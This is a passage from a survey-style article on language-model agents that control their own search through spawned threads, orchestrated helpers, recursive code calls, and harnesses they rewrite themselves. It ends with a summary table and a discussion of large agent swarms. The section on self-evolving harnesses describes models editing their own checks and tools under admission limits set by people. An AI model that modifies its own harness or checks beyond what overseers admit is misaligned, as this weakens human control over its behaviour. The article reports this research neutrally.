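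A model trained in one harness may also have adapted to it. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) proves that, under a common form of reward training, an optimally trained model's preferences between actions reflect how strongly its harness favors each one. Moving the model to another harness therefore changes both the best possible result and how well the model's habits suit the harness. In Mu's experiments, some new harnesses made a trained model do worse, although they allowed a higher score in principle. After further training in them, the model did better than the original agent. Comparing harnesses with a fixed model can therefore underrate a new one. It can also underrate how much people have contributed to the search, because the model's weights may already encode a procedure that people wrote into the training harness.

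## Models that direct their own search through tools and copies

People designed the roles of the subagents that helped most on ProgramBench, but the main agent chose when to call them. Other systems give the model more control. It decides when to branch, what to delegate and when to stop, and the branches run outside its main output, in copies of the model or in programs it writes. Some developers train a model to make these decisions, and others only describe the options in a prompt.

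### Threads that split and rejoin

A model trained on Stream of Search has to fit its whole search, dead ends included, into one output. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, removed this limit for Countdown by giving a small model two extra commands, spawn and join. If it has to make 10 from 1, 4, 6 and 8, a run might go like this:

1. The model begins searching in a main thread.
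2. It writes a spawn command with a short text for each branch it wants to hand over. One text might start from 8 − 6 = 2, which leaves 1, 2 and 4, and another from 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves 1, 8 and 24.
3. The software runs a copy of the model on each text at the same time. A copy sees only its own text.
4. Each copy ends with a join command. The first returns its solution, (4 + 1) × 2 = 10. The second finds nothing and returns no solution.
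5. The main thread continues from its earlier text and the returned results. The failed attempts never take up space in it.

A model with 228 million parameters first learned from scratch to imitate a conventional solver's searches on 500,000 puzzles. These searches mixed depth-first and breadth-first search and handed some branches to child threads. Reinforcement learning then trained the model as both parent and child, rewarding correct final answers. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), a later system of the same kind, lets a model choose to spawn or join threads as well as write text.

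After both stages, the model solved 83.4% of puzzles. A model of the same size that wrote its search as a single chain solved 60.0%, also after reward training. Each thread could hold 4,096 tokens, so the parallel model could write far more in total. Pan and colleagues compared the models more fairly before the reward training, with about 20,000 tokens per puzzle. The parallel model solved 80.1%, and a vote over seven single chains solved 66.6%. Eight single chains reached only 68.4%, even when one correct answer among them was enough. But with fewer than about 4,000 tokens, the parallel model did worse, apparently because it used some of them to organize its threads.

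The reward training raised accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4% and the average number of child threads from 6.1 to 8.2. To test whether the model had also become better at choosing branches, the researchers instructed it to use ten threads both before and after this training. Accuracy was 83.2% before and 83.3% after. The reward had taught the model to search more, and a person could have achieved the same accuracy gain by setting the number of threads to ten. The reward depended only on the answer, so it did not penalize extra threads.

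### An orchestrator with hired help

Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained a much larger model to coordinate helpers. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, calls the system Agent Swarm. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, creates helper agents during a task, gives each an assignment and combines their results. According to *SwarmBench* (2026), such swarms differ from ordinary multi-agent workflows in that the set of helpers is not fixed before the task starts.

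Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, and used frozen earlier versions of the model as helpers. A correct final answer does not prove that every helper did its job, and a wrong one does not prove that they all failed, so a reward based on the answer would be a poor guide for training the helpers. The orchestrator's reward was

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures success on the task. The first rewards creating helpers, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to end up doing all the work itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create helpers with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that helpers complete. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

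Moonshot also limited how long a run could take, using a measure called critical steps:

Critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t )

At each stage *t*, this measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of its slowest helper. If the orchestrator spends one step creating three helpers that take 8, 10 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 steps. If it divides the same work into 12, 13 and 13 steps, the stage counts as 14. Creating more helpers therefore helps only if it shortens the longest branch. The training prompts never mentioned working in parallel, but the tasks were too big for one agent to finish within its limits.

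| Test | One agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, hard questions that require web research | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch, collecting many facts from the web | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. But on BrowseComp, the single agent scores 74.9% if it can clear its history when its context fills up, which reduces the swarm's gain from 17.8 points to 3.5. Much of the swarm's advantage there may come from giving each helper a fresh context. This fits the ARC-AGI-3 results, where better memory also made a large difference.

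These scores don't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of having helpers. The training probably contributed, because accuracy and the number of parallel helpers rose together as training progressed.

Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a product page for a later version that allows up to 300 helpers and 4,000 steps, describes the organization as "designed by AI, not humans". The model designs the helpers' roles in a particular task, but people chose the bonus for creating helpers, the measure of time, the training tasks and the swarm's maximum size.

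Among the systems that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) covers, K2.5 is the only industrial one whose developer has disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also creates subagents, but this alone doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude to coordinate them.

The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* distinguishes two uses of reward in planning. Reward can be an external guide, used to train a separate scoring function that steers a search program such as MCTS, or an internal driver, used to train the model's own choice of actions. Moonshot's orchestrator and the Countdown model are both examples of the second use, although their branches run in separate copies. A model can therefore learn through reward to control a search that runs outside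 it.

### Calling itself on parts of the input

A model can also delegate by writing code. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use this method to handle inputs that are too long to read at once. Their harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only a short description, such as the input's length and first few words. The model might print some lines to see the format, cut the text into 500 pieces, and write a loop that calls a language model on each piece. The harness runs the code, returns the shortened output, and repeats until the code stores a final answer. A few lines of code can make thousands of calls this way, whereas in most agent software the model has to write out every request to a helper.

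Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5 with different levels of recursion, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls:

| Setup | Research questions over 1,000 documents | Totals over a whole dataset | Comparisons of all pairs in a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the input directly | 0% (input too long) | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Code, but no calls to a model | 88.0% | 36.0% | 43.9% |
| Calls to a model | 91.3% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
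| Up to three levels of calls | 92.0% | 58.0% | 76.0% |

On the research questions, nearly all the benefit came from handling the documents through code. OpenCode, the harness from the earlier comparisons, scored slightly higher, at 94.0%, when the documents were in a file. Recursion helped more on the two tasks that depend on almost every entry in a dataset. But on questions about code, it lowered Qwen3-Coder's score from 66% without recursive calls to 44% with three levels. This model often made syntax errors, and each extra level gave them another chance to spread.

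Much of this is division of labour rather than search, because a model that reads every piece and adds up the results is not comparing alternatives. A model comes closer to search when it uses keywords to choose which documents to open, or when it gives up one way of dividing the problem and tries another. Models often recovered from a bad first division, but the first attempt still strongly influenced the result.

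No one trained GPT-5 for this harness, and its choices depended heavily on the prompt, through which people supplied a good part of the strategy. Worked examples improved both how it first divided a problem and its final score, even when they came from an unrelated task. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many connected steps, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% with the recursive harness, and 65.6% when it also had written hints about how to divide the problems. On the mathematics portion, its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% when it had to work out how to divide the problems itself, and rose to 32.0% with the hints.

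A model can control the same harness by following a prompt, or after training by imitation or reward. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 successful runs by the larger Qwen3-Coder, which improved its scores on the four main tests by a median of 28%. They also used rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model on a retrieval task with inputs of 64,000 tokens, and the improvement carried over to inputs of a million tokens.

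*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a version without Python. The model writes a "call" token followed by a question, and the software opens a new context containing only that question. When the model writes a "return" token with an answer, the software closes this context and adds the answer to the previous context. The model learns when to call and return, but a fixed rule determines what it can see.

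### Agents that rewrite their own harness

In all these systems, people wrote the software that carries out the model's commands. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, let models rewrite most of that too. The starting harness was a 49-line program with a short prompt, a command-line tool, and a loop that ends when the model stops calling the tool. Each of five rounds then went as follows:

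1. The model attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks.
2. In a fresh session, the same model, running in the same harness, read the records and scores and edited the harness code. It also left notes for the next round.
3. A program checked that the new version ran and that the model had not added too many lines. The limit fell from 500 lines in the first round to 100 in the last.

The model's weights did not change. GPT-5.6 Sol expanded the harness to 430 lines in one run. Sol and GLM-5.3 each gained about 5 points on unseen tasks from the five benchmarks, and both did about as well as in the professionally built harnesses, Codex and Claude Code. Weaker models benefited less. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished below its starting score. On five other benchmarks, Sol's harness scored about 12.5 points above the original, but most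 of that gain came from one benchmark.

The features that the models added included limits on long outputs, compression of earlier turns, checks before finishing, and independent review of the work. The first two control what information is available to the model. The other two affect when it stops, so they are part of a search procedure that the model wrote for itself.

The rewriting process involved little search. The model made one series of revisions, without rival versions, and Xu's program tested whether each new version worked but did not require a better score. Other systems do compare versions. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the model writes several candidate harnesses, tests them, and decides when to stop. People set only the interface through which tasks arrive. Huxiu describes an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses test results to evaluate changes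 to its own harness code and raised its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50%.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates the mechanism that proposes a change from the one that admits it. In Xu's experiment, the model could propose almost any change, and a fixed program decided which to admit. Xu added the limit on new lines because, in early trials without one, the harness filled up with rules that suited only individual tasks. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a stricter admission process that treats each edit like a change to safety-critical software, tests it on held-out tasks and provides a way to undo it.

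A self-written harness doesn't fit any of the three origins in the table at the start. The model wrote the new rules as code after reading the results of its own attempts, so they were neither written by people nor trained into the weights. The scores played a role similar to reward, but they led to changes in the software, not the model.

### A discussion inside one output

Some search procedures now run in many copies of a model, and researchers had earlier improved answers by prompting several models to debate one another. But Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found that the reasoning within a single output from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B often reads like such a debate.

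Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the outputs for 8,262 problems from R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base. R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to pose a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift to another perspective. These figures account for R1's longer outputs.

R1's conversational style comes partly from DeepSeek's training examples. The number of "voices" is also a matter of interpretation. When Kim and colleagues tested the labelling on transcripts of human debates with the names removed, it assigned 82% of the words to the right person with two speakers and 69% with four.

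The researchers then tested whether the style affects performance. In a small model distilled from R1, they strengthened a feature that is active when a speaker expresses surprise with words such as "Oh!". The model's accuracy on Countdown rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening the feature also led to more checking and backtracking, so the gain may come from this extra search rather than from any exchange between voices. But Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis attributes only about a fifth of the gain to such habits and does not explain the rest.

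Another experiment avoids the problem with DeepSeek's examples. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting, and its reasoning came to include more self-questioning and objections. Before the reward training, they also trained some models on dialogues between several characters and others on single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of reward training, Qwen solved about 38% of puzzles if it had first trained on dialogues and 28% if it had trained on single-voice solutions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Qwen without any preliminary training eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so for that model the dialogues mainly sped up learning.

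These voices are less independent than separate copies. A child thread in the Countdown system receives only the text its parent sends, whereas each new voice in a chain of thought has everything the earlier voices wrote in its context. If all the voices accept the same mistake at the start, the model has no fresh context in which to notice it.

### About 10,000 agents on one problem

The largest public search of this kind is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open math problems. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first one.

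OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the agents were organized. They ran on an unreleased model and could execute code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could send messages within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

OpenAI's staff made many of the decisions above the level of the group:

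- They gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.
- After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
- They encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The successful group received such a prompt.
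- They switched the agents to a newer version of the model while the work was under way.

In effect, people ran a slow outer search by keeping several branches open, moving effort to the one that looked most promising, and passing results between them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* mentions both the agents' autonomy and the human direction in the phrase "autonomous AI agents under their direction", where "their" refers to OpenAI's mathematicians.

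The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem and produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 per message. This suggests they did most of their work separately between messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

OpenAI did not explain in this account how the agents in a group coordinated, including whether some directed others, how a message reached the right recipients among 10,000, and how a group gave up on an approach. It also did not describe the rule for stopping or say whether it had trained the model to coordinate, as Moonshot did. The search could have relied on a learned skill, on human instructions in the harness, or on a general model that worked out for itself how to organize the agents.

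It is also unclear how much the communication helped, because there was no comparison run. A smaller physics project offers some evidence. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports that agents that shared findings did better than isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools. The agents that shared findings searched more widely, combined ideas, and built on one another's results. Adding more agents did not always help. On one of two physical models, the best score rose from 7.1 with five agents to 10.6 with 18, and hardly changed with 48. On the other, five agents did as well as 48.

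### Asking about each decision separately

The two questions from the beginning, where the search runs and where the procedure came from, still apply to these systems, but the answers now differ from one decision to the next within the same system.

| System | Where the branches run | What the model decides | Where its way of deciding came from | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' Countdown model | Parallel threads of text | When to split, what to pass on, what to return | A solver's examples, then reward | The two commands and the solver |
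| Kimi K2.5 | Separate helper agents | Which helpers to create and what to assign them | Reward, with a temporary bonus for helpers | The reward, the frozen helpers, the maximum size |
| Zhang and colleagues' harness with GPT-5 | Code and calls to a smaller model | How to divide the input, when to call, when to finish | General training and a prompt | The Python session and the depth of calls |
| Xu's self-written harness | Wherever the model's code runs them | Its tools, memory and checks before stopping | Code that the model wrote after seeing its scores | The tasks, the starting program, the limit on edits |
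| Discussion in R1's reasoning | One chain of thought | When to object or change approach | Reward, after conversational examples | The examples and the reward |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | Groups of agents | The work within groups; details undisclosed | Undisclosed | Problem versions, moves between problems, shared ideas |

Neither "learned" nor "imposed" describes all of K2.5, though each may be right about different parts of it. The orchestrator learned when to create a helper, but Moonshot set the maximum number of helpers, and each helper uses skills from an earlier stage of training.

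Researchers can find out what the model's control contributes by changing who makes one decision and keeping everything else the same. Pan and colleagues took a decision away from the model by fixing the number of threads at ten, and the benefit of reward training disappeared. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes a test that instead gives the model a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no special training for the job, chooses which earlier solution to extend, which a fixed rule does in ordinary tree search. It can't suggest ideas or write instructions for the agents that do the work, so any advantage over a fixed rule must come from better choices.

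Those agents run on a weaker model, MiniMax M2.5, which struggled when the researchers gave it the job of choosing branches, even in this reduced form. *SwarmResearch* reports that a fuller version of the system, without this restriction on the orchestrator, matched or beat competing methods on 13 of 15 open-ended optimization tasks. That comparison measures the whole system, so it can't show how much of the success came from the model's choice of branches.
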